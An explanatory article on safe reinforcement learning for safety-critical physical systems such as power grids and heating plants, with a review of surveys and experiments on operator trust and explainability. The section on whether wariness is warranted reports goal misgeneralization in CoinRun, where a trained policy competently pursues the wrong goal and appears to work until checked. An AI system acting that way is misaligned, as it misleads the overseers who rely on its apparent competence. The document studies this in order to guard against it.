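# Safe reinforcement learning for power grids, vehicles and other safety-critical physical systems

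## Reinforcement learning in physical systems that must not fail

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a decision rule by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its rule to maximize its total score over time. Researchers have trained RL programs to play Go and backgammon, to move robot arms and, mostly in simulation, to run power grids, vehicles and factory equipment. A bad decision on a power line can destroy equipment or black out a town, and engineers have so far given RL programs little unsupervised control over such systems.

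Engineers call such machinery, together with the software that runs it, a cyber-physical system. The *cyber physical systems* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as "a system integrating computation with physical processes". Another entry, *cyber-physical systems CPS*, lists traffic flow management, smart manufacturing and energy supply among the fields where these systems occur. A thermostat wired to a boiler also qualifies, though its failure usually doesn't hurt anyone seriously. In *Safety Critical Systems*, Knight reserves the term "safety-critical" for systems whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment, such as aircraft flight control and nuclear systems. Power grids belong in that class because a breach of line or voltage limits can set off cascading failures and large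 blackouts (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, 2026).

Safety and reliability are different properties. Reliable systems can be unsafe, according to the notes for *CSCI 441*, a software engineering course at Fort Hays State University. An insulin pump that always delivers exactly the programmed dose is reliable, but if somebody programs too high a dose, it will deliver an overdose every time.

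### Learning to hold a voltage

Distribution networks commonly have to keep voltage within 5% of its rated value. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) gives the example of a 110 V rating, where the voltage must stay between 104.5 V and 115.5 V. Engineers express voltage as a fraction of the rated value, so the permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05. On a street of houses with rooftop solar panels, the voltage rises at noon because the panels push power into the line. The inverters that connect the panels to the line can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating-current flow that shifts voltage without delivering net energy.

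The same work models the network with a linear equation, v = Rp + Xq + 1, where v is voltage, p is active power, q is reactive power, and R and X describe the wires. With invented numbers, the equation for this street at noon might be v = 1.06 + 0.1q. If the controller does nothing, the voltage is 1.06, which is above the limit. If it sets q to −0.2, the voltage falls to 1.04.

In RL, the *state* is the situation at one moment, here the voltage, the solar output and perhaps the time of day. The *action* is the choice of q. The *transition* is the change from one state to the next. Researchers model it as random because it depends partly on the action and partly on clouds and on neighbours switching on ovens. The *reward* is the score. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and in current work it is usually a neural network, a large formula with thousands or millions of adjustable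 numbers. The states, actions, transitions and rewards together form a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

The program maximises the *discounted return*, a sum over time written as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on (García and Fernández, 2015, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a research factory's heating network that acts every 180 seconds, or 480 times a day. At γ = 0.99, a saving one day away counts for less than 1% as much as the same saving now. The system saves money by storing heat for the hours when electricity prices make this worthwhile,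 so a controller with that discount factor would have almost no incentive to plan across the daily price cycle.

Training typically starts from a policy that is close to random. The program acts, observes the reward, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. To discover a better action, it must try one whose result it does not yet know, which is called *exploration*. A common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise picks the best action found so far. On the street, a random draw of q = −1.5 drops the voltage to 0.91. ε-greedy treats that draw no differently from a harmless one. García and Fernández observe that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions".

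### The controllers already in place

A learned controller has to compete with existing controllers that work, the simplest of which follow fixed rules. When voltage collapses in an emergency, utilities disconnect customers according to preset thresholds, a scheme called under-voltage load shedding. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, describe it as the standard approach but say it usually disconnects far more load than it should. Industrial heating plants use hysteresis rules, which switch a boiler on at one temperature and off at another. Lademann and colleagues call such strategies generally robust but limited when targets conflict.

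Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the next step up, uses three terms to correct the error, which is the difference between the measured value and the target. The proportional term makes a correction proportional to the current error. With a gain of 5 on the street, a reading of 1.06 produces q = −0.3, which lowers the voltage to 1.03. The next correction is weaker, so the voltage rises to 1.045, and after a few more rounds it settles at 1.04, inside the band but off target. The integral term accumulates past error and removes this remaining offset. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) repeats a figure from earlier literature that PID controllers run over 95% of the control loops in process industries.

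At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the system to forecast the coming period and computes the sequence of actions that gives the best forecast while respecting the limits. It carries out only the first action, then repeats the process with new measurements. The calculation includes the voltage band explicitly as a condition that the plan must meet. MPC requires an accurate model, and the computer must solve an optimisation problem at every step. In tests reported in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025), MPC with explicit limits did best, but PID with a small modification for saturated actuators also did well and needed only a few parameters and a simple tuning procedure.

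*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of what RL promises beyond these methods. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and the trained network then computes its output almost instantly. RL can also learn from data where nobody has a usable equation, as with bidding in an electricity market, and it can adapt where solar and wind output make the uncertainty hard to specify.

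RL saves less modelling work than promised, because most of that work is still needed to build the simulator where the controller is trained. Su and colleagues write that RL does not require a pre-built physical model, but they also report that grid researchers work mainly in simulated environments, some built from physics and some fitted to data. Every earlier study of industrial energy systems that Lademann and colleagues reviewed also relied on a simulator.

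### How a learned controller can cause harm

Unsafe exploration is a danger during training, so if the program trains on the real street, the residents get the 0.91. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, note that real systems have no separate training copy and that exploratory actions on them "are rarely without consequence". The danger returns after installation if the controller keeps learning.

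A mistake in the reward is made before training starts and can cause harm for as long as the policy runs. Su and colleagues cite a voltage study that measures violations by adding up how far each voltage lies outside the allowed band, so a voltage of 1.06 against a limit of 1.05 counts as an overshoot of 0.01. Suppose the reward subtracts the amount of reactive power used, plus a penalty weight λ times the overshoot, and that bringing the street down to 1.05 takes 0.1 units of reactive power. With λ = 5, the penalty for the overshoot is only 0.05, so the policy with the highest reward leaves the voltage above the limit. With λ = 20, the penalty is 0.2, so the policy corrects the voltage, but only to 1.05, because absorbing more reactive power would lower the reward without reducing the penalty further. The optimal policy therefore holds the voltage exactly at the limit, with no margin. Su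 and colleagues report more generally that policies ignore limits when the weight is too low and become overly cautious when it is too high, and that some hover at the limit and occasionally cross it.

Terms missing from a reward function are harder to notice than badly chosen weights. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that operators often leave safety limits unspecified because they take them for granted, and that people who optimise one metric tend to discover afterwards that they cared about others too. In the heating network, the manufacturer wants the combined heat and power units to average at least three hours per run, since frequent starts wear them out. A reward that counts only energy costs would not penalise shorter runs.

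Distribution shift occurs when conditions in use differ from those in training. If a street gains a row of car chargers, a policy trained on last year's data will still output an action, even though nothing in its training covered the new chargers. To test the effect, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took policies trained on four simulated tasks, including a cart balancing a pole and several walking robots, and then altered physical parameters such as the pole's length. In many cases the policy failed completely. Industrial plants change constantly as machines age, operators add components and new tariffs take effect, and Lademann and colleagues warn that each change may require an updated simulator and a retrained policy.

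The sim-to-real gap resembles distribution shift, except that the mismatch is present from the first day of use, because the policy was trained in a simulator that leaves out parts of the real system. A Vanderbilt University dissertation, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes policies trained this way as "brittle" and their transfer to real equipment as often catastrophic. Even after careful modelling and calibration against plant data, the simulator of the heating network was off by 6% for accumulated electrical energy and 5% for gas over two days. Field trials are needed to measure how much such errors reduce performance.

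Faulty or partial sensing causes trouble during both training and operation. If the street's voltmeter sticks at 1.00 while the true voltage climbs to 1.08, the policy treats the voltage as normal. During training, the same fault leads the policy to learn that its actions have no effect. In experiments by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, stuck sensors and sensors that dropped out both degraded performance significantly. Working sensors can also provide too little information. Each storage tank in the heating network has three temperature sensors, too few to establish how much heat a layered tank holds, even though Lademann and colleagues consider their factory unusually well instrumented.

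These hazards overlap with a list that has become a standard reference. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, set out nine obstacles to practical use, and the 2020 paper added experiments. The nine are:

- learning on a live system from few samples;
- delays in sensors, actuators or rewards;
- large numbers of state and action variables;
- limits that the system must never or rarely violate;
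- partial observation and changing conditions;
- rewards with several aims or a poor specification;
- the need to act in real time;
- learning from fixed logs of past operation;
- policies that operators can have explained to them.

Obstacles that barely affect an RL algorithm one at a time can severely degrade its performance in combination. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined mild versions of several obstacles, including a three-step delay in actions and observations and a 1% chance that a sensor would stick. Each obstacle alone had left a good RL algorithm close to its best score. With all of them present, one algorithm's score on a simulated walking humanoid fell from 934 to 103, even though it had trained under those conditions. The drop was smaller on a simulated four-legged robot, from 999 to 788. These experiments date from 2020 and tested algorithms that weren't designed for such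 obstacles, on simulated robots rather than a power grid, so they are little help in predicting how badly a current method would do on a grid. They are still a reason to distrust tests that vary only one difficulty at a time.

### Opacity and unreliability

A policy is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot tell from its parameters why it produces a given action. Su and colleagues compare methods and rate conventional optimisation as strongly interpretable, because its physics and mathematics make faults easy to trace. They list safe RL as "black-box", with some variants that are easier to interpret.

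Whether a controller is safe is a separate question from whether people can understand it, though the Vanderbilt dissertation pairs the two concerns when it calls RL behaviour hard to interpret and predict. The proportional rule from the street has a single parameter, its gain, and any engineer can understand it fully. Yet raising the gain from 5 to 20 makes the rule dangerous, with successive voltages of 1.06, 0.94, 1.18 and 0.70 if the inverter is large enough to deliver the q the rule calls for. Now suppose a neural network that nobody can interpret chooses q, but the inverter accepts only values between −1.1 and −0.1. By the street's equation, the voltage then stays between 0.95 and 1.05 whatever the network outputs. This is the idea behind a safety filter, which works without anyone having to understand the network. Its guarantee is only as good as the equation, which holds at noon but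 not at midnight.

Opacity still matters, though less directly, because it removes one way to check whether a controller is reliable before it runs and to find out what went wrong afterwards. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues make both points, arguing that owners and operators need reassurance about a controller's intentions and insight into its failures. Lademann and colleagues add that a well-performing RL controller may run a plant in patterns quite unlike the familiar rules, and that this alone can reduce acceptance. A perfectly readable controller could meet the same resistance, since operators would be reacting to its unfamiliar behaviour.

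### What researchers mean by "safe"

García and Fernández define safe RL as the process of learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. Later surveys repeat this definition, which includes methods that ensure reasonable performance without enforcing safety constraints. García and Fernández add that risk in this literature need not be physical, and in many papers it refers to variation in returns.

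Their 2015 taxonomy has two branches. In the first, researchers change what the program maximises. They may optimise the worst case, weigh the return against a measure of risk such as its variance, or maximise the return subject to a limit on some other expected quantity. Much of the later theory builds on this last approach, known as the constrained problem. The remaining methods in this branch borrow criteria from finance. In the second branch, researchers keep the goal and change how the program explores. They can supply prior knowledge, recorded demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or they can use a measure of risk to guide exploration.

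An example from Heger, cited by García and Fernández, shows why the choice of goal matters. Two policies have expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. Ordinary RL selects the first because its expected return is higher, but in the worst case that policy returns only 44 + 2γ, while the second still returns 310 + 2γ. Choosing the first therefore raises the expected return by 1 but lowers the worst-case return by 266. An engineer in charge of a grid would probably choose the second. Worst-case planning has a drawback too, since a worst-case learning method proved extremely pessimistic in one experiment described in the survey by García and Fernández.

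*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five definitions of safety. The two general ones are protection from harm and control of known dangers down to an acceptable level of risk. The other three apply to learning programs. A program may count as safe if it never enters states that people have labelled unsafe, if it acts as people wish, or if it can always return to any state it has visited, so that every error is reversible. The voltage band fits the definition based on labelled states. Reversibility is less suitable because the voltage can return to normal after the equipment on the line has burned.

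Su and colleagues distinguish instantaneous limits, which apply at every step, from cumulative ones, which apply to a total or an average. This may be the most useful distinction for physical equipment. If a street's voltage is 1.00 per unit for 99 steps and 1.15 for one, its average deviation is only 0.0015, which hides the spike. Su and colleagues also separate hard limits, which a method guarantees, from soft ones, which it only encourages. They write that most grid limits have to hold at every instant, yet the most common safe RL technique in power systems cannot guarantee strict compliance. A method called "safe" in a paper's title may therefore guarantee less than an operator would assume.

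### Two claims and a rival

Researchers often give two explanations for why RL controllers remain rare in such systems. One is that operators, engineers and the public hesitate to trust a controller whose workings they cannot understand. The technical literature mostly asserts this claim about people's attitudes rather than testing it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' 2020 paper includes experiments on eight of its nine obstacles but not on explainability, because, they say, measuring it objectively is not trivial.

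The other claim is that safety and reliability decide whether anyone adopts a learned controller. *SAVER* (2021), a study of voltage regulation, names the lack of formal guarantees as a major obstacle, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* calls safety a fundamental barrier. Both papers also propose a safety method, which this diagnosis helps justify. Su and colleagues observe that the rare cases of training on real equipment come mainly from low-risk settings such as building energy management, which gives the claim some circumstantial support.

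Another explanation depends on neither claim. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) contrasts RL's successes in games and simulation with its lack of widespread industrial adoption. The cause could be that PID and MPC already work well enough that the improvement from RL is too small or too costly to obtain. Lademann and colleagues describe burdens that support this view: simulators take substantial effort to build and maintain, training is expensive, and the policy needs retraining when the plant changes. These burdens remain in their heating network even though a mistake by the learned policy should do little harm, because the old rule-based controller takes over whenever the buffer tank leaves its permitted temperature range. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) offers a compromise that also fits this explanation. An RL program searches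 a simulated industrial process for good settings and passes them to an ordinary PID controller. Gu, who works for Liveline Technologies, reports that this controller matches the best RL performance. If that held up on real plants, many owners could get the improvement without installing a neural network.

The explanations are not fully independent, because safety measures can reduce the benefit of RL. The heating controller could only turn each energy converter off or set it to one of two preset temperatures. This restriction was meant to keep the plant stable, but it gave up part of the possible saving. Cases where one factor is missing would tell the explanations apart. If safety concerns hold RL back, adoption should be higher where failures do little damage or a trusted fallback limits it. If cost and benefit decide, adoption should stay low even there, and rise only where RL could save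 substantial money over existing controllers. If opacity matters in itself, people should treat a readable and an unreadable controller differently even when both have the same safety record.

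## Studies of people: opacity, distrust and the effect of explanations

Testing the claim that opacity makes people wary requires surveys and experiments on people. The most relevant surveys cover grid experts' views on machine learning in general, control engineers' views on families of control methods, and the public's views on driverless cars. None singles out RL, and few examine why people hesitate.

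### Grid experts and control engineers

*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) analyses answers from about 110 people who use or develop machine learning for grid operation. System operators and utilities made up 52% of respondents, academics 26% and vendors 22%. The paper counts RL as machine learning, but its figures do not separate RL from programs that only predict. Sixty-three percent of respondents thought machine learning important for operating the power system. People who already work with a technology tend to think well of it, so this figure probably overstates enthusiasm in the average control room.

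Of the respondents, 48% said machine learning was already used to forecast demand and the output of small generators. Far fewer said it was used for grid monitoring (8%) or unplanned emergencies (5%), although another 60% gave emergencies medium or high priority. Safety concerns could explain this pattern, because a person can review a forecast before it affects the grid, while an emergency leaves little time for review. The pattern could also arise simply because forecasting tools are mature and already on the market.

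The obstacles that Cremer and colleagues quantify are mostly practical. Poor data, or missing links between data sources, held back 65% of respondents. Fitting the software into older systems was difficult for 40%, and half described scattered interest across departments, with isolated prototypes and no common plan. These findings fit the rival explanation that learned controllers bring too little benefit for the trouble involved. Cremer and colleagues also write that operators may need explanations of the software's predictions before they trust it, but they cite earlier literature for this and give no survey figure.

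In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini make the stronger claim that RL decisions are unintelligible, and therefore unacceptable, to human operators. Marchesini and others developed an RL benchmark with transmission operators, so the claim may reflect what operators told them, but the paper contains no interviews or survey that would let a reader check this.

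An older survey covers control engineers. In 2018 the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019) asked the members of its Industry Committee to rate the impact that a list of control methods had had in industry. The committee had about 80 members, most of whom had spent their careers in industry. PID control came first, with 91% rating its impact high, and 62% gave model predictive control the same rating. For "intelligent control", the category where a neural-network policy would most naturally belong, 24% rated the impact high and 38% rated it low or nil. The survey did not list RL separately.

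The low score for intelligent control is weak support for the opacity claim, because three methods that rest on published equations, often with proofs of stability, scored no higher. Robust control, which is designed to tolerate errors in the model, got 26%, nonlinear control 21% and adaptive control 18%. The comparison does not rule opacity out, since a plant operator may find a nonlinear controller as hard to follow as a neural network. It does show that mathematical transparency alone was not enough to get these methods widely used in factories. IFAC points instead to knowledge of the particular industry, computing platforms, economic factors and workforce. Respondents were hardly hostile to intelligent control, since 59% expected it to have a high impact five years ahead.

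### The public and driverless cars

Polls on driverless cars have much larger samples but are less relevant to the question. A respondent who feels uneasy about a driverless car is judging a product, a company and a change in society, and may have no view on how the software learned to drive.

In February 2026, pollsters asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable, and 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. Among the 5% who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of that gap must come from self-selection, since nervous people are less likely to take a ride.

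A survey by Cox Automotive gives slightly better evidence of cause and effect. According to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026), 83% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi said that their opinion of autonomous vehicles had improved afterwards. The riders were still volunteers recalling an earlier opinion, and Cox found that about one in five people had ridden, four times Pew's share, so the two samples may differ considerably. If the improvement is real, these passengers became less wary even though the ride did not make the software any easier to understand.

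Safety matters to people who are hesitant about self-driving vehicles. One reason for hesitation that Marketplace lists is that 64% would want the vehicle to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, which is a demand about results. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that the motoring association AAA interviewed more than 1,000 US drivers in January 2025 and found 61% nervous about riding in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66% a year earlier.

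People worry at least as much about jobs. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports a University of California San Diego analysis of answers from 4,631 US adults. About 85% expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, and just over 62% would probably or definitely not want to ride in one. The answers date from late 2021, according to Newsmax's *Most Americans Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026), before robotaxis were common. People who knew more about the vehicles were more willing to ride but also more likely to expect job losses and wider inequality, so it is not clear that better explanations of the technology would reassure people.

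In a YouGov poll of eight countries, tabulated in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, 73% of Britons were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving car, against 44% of Singaporeans and 41% of Poles. The software is equally opaque in each country, so here too something other than opacity must explain the differences. In Britain, where more than 60% expected harm to employment, worry about jobs is probably part of the explanation.

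### Explaining one policy in four ways

Methods for explaining a learned policy are easiest to compare on a single case. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to control the battery of an office building with solar panels on a research campus in Karlsruhe. The policy receives 21 inputs, including the battery's state of charge, the electricity price, the weather, and forecasts of price and demand for the next hour. It sets the battery's current between −60 amperes (discharging) and +60 amperes (charging), and earns reward for lowering the electricity bill. The best policy often charged the battery at night, when demand was low, so that the building bought less power in the morning.

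This example uses real methods with invented readings. At 3 a.m., with the battery at 40%, the policy charges it at 30 amperes, and an operator wants to know why.

A *saliency map* shows how sensitive the action is to each input. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) computes it for a learned controller of factory air compressors as |∂π/∂sⱼ|, the size of the change in the action π when input sⱼ changes slightly. For a policy that sees images, the result is a heat map laid over the picture, hence the name. In the battery example, one extra cent on the price might lower the charging current by 4 amperes, and one extra percentage point of charge might lower it by 0.5. The operator learns that price matters most at this moment. But the ranking depends on units, since the figure for price becomes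 400 when expressed per euro, so somebody has to put the inputs on a common scale first. The map also doesn't show the reason for the action, because it leaves out what the policy gains by charging now.

A related technique, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to estimate how much each input contributed to an action. The contributions add up to the difference between that action and the policy's average action. If the average current is 5 amperes and the policy chooses 30, SHAP might attribute 18 amperes of the difference to the low price, 9 to the half-empty battery and −2 to the demand forecast. Researchers disagree about whether to use it. Butt and colleagues reject SHAP for RL because a policy's actions depend on whole sequences of states, which in their view makes the contributions unstable. Bezold and colleagues use it alongside gradients and hand-made test inputs, and conclude that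 air pressure and the demand forecast dominate their policy's decisions. Agreement between several methods gives some protection against error, but methods that examine the same network one state at a time can all miss the same errors.

*Counterfactual* explanations answer "why not something else?" by running the alternative in a simulator. The operator asks what would happen if the battery stayed idle until 5 a.m., and the tool replies that the day's bill would rise by €1.40. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, extend the idea beyond single actions, using a simulated process with four connected water tanks. A user can ask for a more "conservative" version of the policy, which the program builds by moving each action only part of the way towards the original:

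new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

With α = 0.5, a policy that jumps from 0 to 40 amperes and stays there becomes one that goes to 20, then 30, then 35. A user can also ask how a simple on-off rule would have performed, which is close to asking whether the learned policy is worth buying. A group of language models translates the user's request into a calculation, and it chose the correct tool 96.7% of the time. That figure measures how accurately requests are routed, not whether an engineer understands the policy better afterwards. Any error in the simulator also carries over into the answers.

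*Distillation* replaces the network with a model that people can read. Butt and colleagues recorded the policy's actions, sorted them into charge, idle and discharge, and trained a decision tree of at most five levels to imitate them. The tree first checks the state of charge. If it is above 90%, the battery discharges; otherwise the tree checks further inputs, including the price, the price forecast for the next half hour and the humidity. An operator can easily follow the tree, but it is a different controller from the original policy. On the test data, the original policy beat the existing system by 568 euros and the tree beat it by 29, so about 95% of the gain came from behaviour that the tree does not reproduce.

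*World-model* explanations work backwards from what the user expected. A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) added a second network that takes the outcome the user wanted and the action leading to it, and generates the situation that would have come before. Suppose the operator had expected the battery to stay idle. The model might generate the same night with the battery at 85% instead of 40%. If the operator knows the battery is actually at 85%, the explanation has revealed a faulty sensor. Singh and colleagues value this kind of explanation because a user who cannot retrain a policy can often still change its surroundings.

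Butt and colleagues also removed one input at a time, retrained the policy and compared the profits, a method that shows how easily an explanation can mislead. Without solar output, the best policy's gain fell from 568 to 357. Without humidity it fell to 32.5, which would make humidity far more important than solar output. For a policy trained with another algorithm, removing humidity raised the gain from 223 to 342. Two training runs of an RL program can produce quite different policies, so these differences probably reflect chance as well as the importance of the input. Each retrained policy is also a new policy, so an operator can learn little from its score about which inputs the installed policy relies on.

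Butt and colleagues write that their approach increases trust, but they say that evaluating it with human subjects was outside the scope of their work, so the claim is still a prediction.

### Do explanations help the people who read them?

Singh and colleagues recruited 70 adults online, aged 19 to 73, and randomly assigned 37 to a group that received explanations and 33 to a group that did not. Participants watched videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to make coffee in a small game world but went wrong. The recipes were deliberately odd, and one included lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense about kitchens.

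In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed the robot's surroundings after training by removing an object it needed, moving that object, blocking it, or removing an object the robot did not need. Both groups saw the video and four snapshots from it. The explanation group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing surroundings in which the policy would have taken the correct action. Participants then named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

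| Change to the robot's world | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The improvement in diagnosis is large and appears in every scenario. When the robot failed because an irrelevant object had disappeared, people without explanations did worse than chance, presumably because they looked for a sensible reason and there was none for the policy to depend on that object. Even with explanations, nearly three in four people got that scenario wrong. An engineer would most want to catch this kind of fault, because nobody would think to test for it.

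Participants with explanations also reported a lower workload (p ≈ 0.0001) and more satisfaction with the error reports (p ≈ 0.004). The average time per scenario was 3.55 minutes with the extra images and 3.68 without, a difference easily explained by chance.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Participants in the explanation group reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034). If explanations had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. But Singh and colleagues tested four hypotheses, and a common correction for multiple tests would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125. The trust result would miss that threshold, while the other three would pass. The p-value also does not measure the size of the gap. It is also somewhat unclear what participants were rating, because one questionnaire item, "I am wary of the tool", could refer to the robot or to the report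 that explained its failure.

The participants were members of the public who had several minutes to study a failure that had already happened. Their task resembled an engineer's work after an incident, but had little in common with that of a control-room operator during a voltage collapse or a driver who has two seconds to take the wheel. The study is therefore not evidence that explanations would help in those situations.

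### Advice in the controller's own style

Air traffic controllers are much closer to the people whose attitudes matter, since they are responsible for safety and have years of practice. MAHALO, an EU-funded research project, gave controllers advice from learned programs. It independently varied transparency, which is how much information they received about the reasons for the advice, and conformance, which is how closely the advice matched the controller's own way of solving the problem.

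*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* suggests that unfamiliar advice looks like "Stupid AI" without reasons and merely "Peculiar AI" with them, while familiar advice without reasons is "Confusing AI". If opacity alone caused distrust, adding reasons should restore trust whatever the advice.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes an experiment with 34 working air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. The analysis covers 32 of them because two sets of data were faulty. Each controller first resolved 36 simulated conflicts, in which two aircraft were heading for the same point at the same altitude. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to supervise an automated agent that proposed a change of heading whenever it found a conflict. They could accept the advice, alter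 it or, in Sweden, reject it.

The advice came from a model of the individual controller's habits, a neural network trained on the whole group's solutions, or an RL program. The RL program tuned an existing conflict-avoidance algorithm to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of controllers' preferences. The advice had three levels of transparency: a line showing the new heading, the same line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and both of these with a written explanation that included the target separation distance. Each controller saw all nine combinations of source and transparency in each of two traffic scenarios.

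Conformance affected whether controllers accepted the advice, how far they agreed with it, and how similar they judged it to their own solution. For the RL program's advice, separation distance was particularly important, and controllers whose preferred margin was closer to the proposed one responded more favourably. The main effects that Westin and colleagues name in their summary of the study all concern conformance, not transparency, but this alone does not prove that the diagrams and texts had no effect.

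Westin and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which researchers showed sixteen controllers advice that replayed their own past solutions, disguised so that they would not recognise them. The controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded faster.

These experiments support the warning from Lademann and colleagues that unfamiliar behaviour alone can make operators less willing to accept a program. Controllers may have good reason to resist. One who keeps a wider margin than the program may be allowing for wind or a pilot's slow response, which a simulator can easily omit. The studies used only two traffic scenarios, and there was too little data to train the individual models, so the team built them from patterns in each controller's repeated solutions. A person made the final decision in both experiments, so neither measured how controllers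 would feel about a program that turned the aircraft itself.

### Is the wariness warranted?

A well-known video game experiment suggests that people's wariness would often be right, even if their reasons for it were poor. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy trained to play CoinRun, in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the far right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the policy still cleared the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the score could not show which of the two the policy had learned to pursue.

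This failure is worse than the collapse under distribution shift described earlier, because the policy still acts competently but towards the wrong goal, and so appears to work until someone checks the result. Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the error much rarer, so varying the training conditions is a practical safeguard. The battery policy faces a milder form of the same hazard. Its data run from late June to late September, so any pattern peculiar to summer could have earned as much reward as a rule that holds all year. To check for this, Butt and colleagues ran their policies on a simulated full year and found that the best ones still made a profit, which the decision tree could not have shown.

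*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) gives reason to doubt that saliency maps could have exposed the CoinRun policy beforehand. Atrey and colleagues reviewed how researchers used such maps to interpret game-playing policies and found that many of the explanations were subjective or impossible to refute. They then tested some of them, including one from Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to open a tunnel and send the ball behind the bricks. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, and researchers had inferred that the policy was aiming for it. Atrey and colleagues rearranged the bricks so that the tunnel was somewhere else. If the inference were correct, the highlighted area should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not do so reliably.

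They concluded that a saliency map is useful for forming a hypothesis about a policy, which somebody must then test by changing the situation. An operator who sees the coin highlighted would assume that the coin is the policy's goal. If that is wrong, the false reassurance could be worse for someone responsible for a grid than no explanation.

### Readable models or tested ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) concludes from problems of this kind that nobody should install a neural network if a short list of rules performs as well. She argues that an explanation matching the original model everywhere would be the original model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate,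 particularly for data whose inputs have a clear meaning.

The battery study supports her first argument, since its tree misses most of what the policy does. The readable tree also gave up nearly all the profit, which seems to count against her second argument. But it was built only to imitate a network, not optimised for profit, and it had three actions where the network had a continuous range. A controller designed to be readable from the start could do much better. The PID controller that Gu tuned with RL is an example, if its reported match with the best RL performance holds outside simulation.

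London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that people should demand proof that a system performs reliably in a specified use, and that understanding its mechanism is no substitute for that proof. He points out that doctors were justified in prescribing aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because its effects were well established. But plausible theories about mechanisms have led doctors to use harmful treatments.

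London's argument is the more convincing one for deciding whether to let a controller act. The voltage example showed that a fully readable rule can be dangerous and that a simple limit can keep an unreadable network safe. Formal verification, which proves that a network's outputs stay within bounds for a whole range of inputs, also doesn't require anyone to understand the network. However, his comparison with medicine is weaker for power grids. A drug trial can enrol thousands of patients with the disease, but grid operators cannot cause blackouts to test a policy, and they have the fewest records of the situations they fear most.

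Readability is most useful in that gap. An engineer who sees the month of the year near the top of a decision tree, in a policy trained on one summer, knows at once which test to run next, even though no test result would have prompted the question. A readable controller is therefore the better choice when it performs as well as an unreadable one. Where realistic tests are impossible, a modest loss of performance may also be acceptable, but a 95% loss would leave most owners with no reason to replace what they have.

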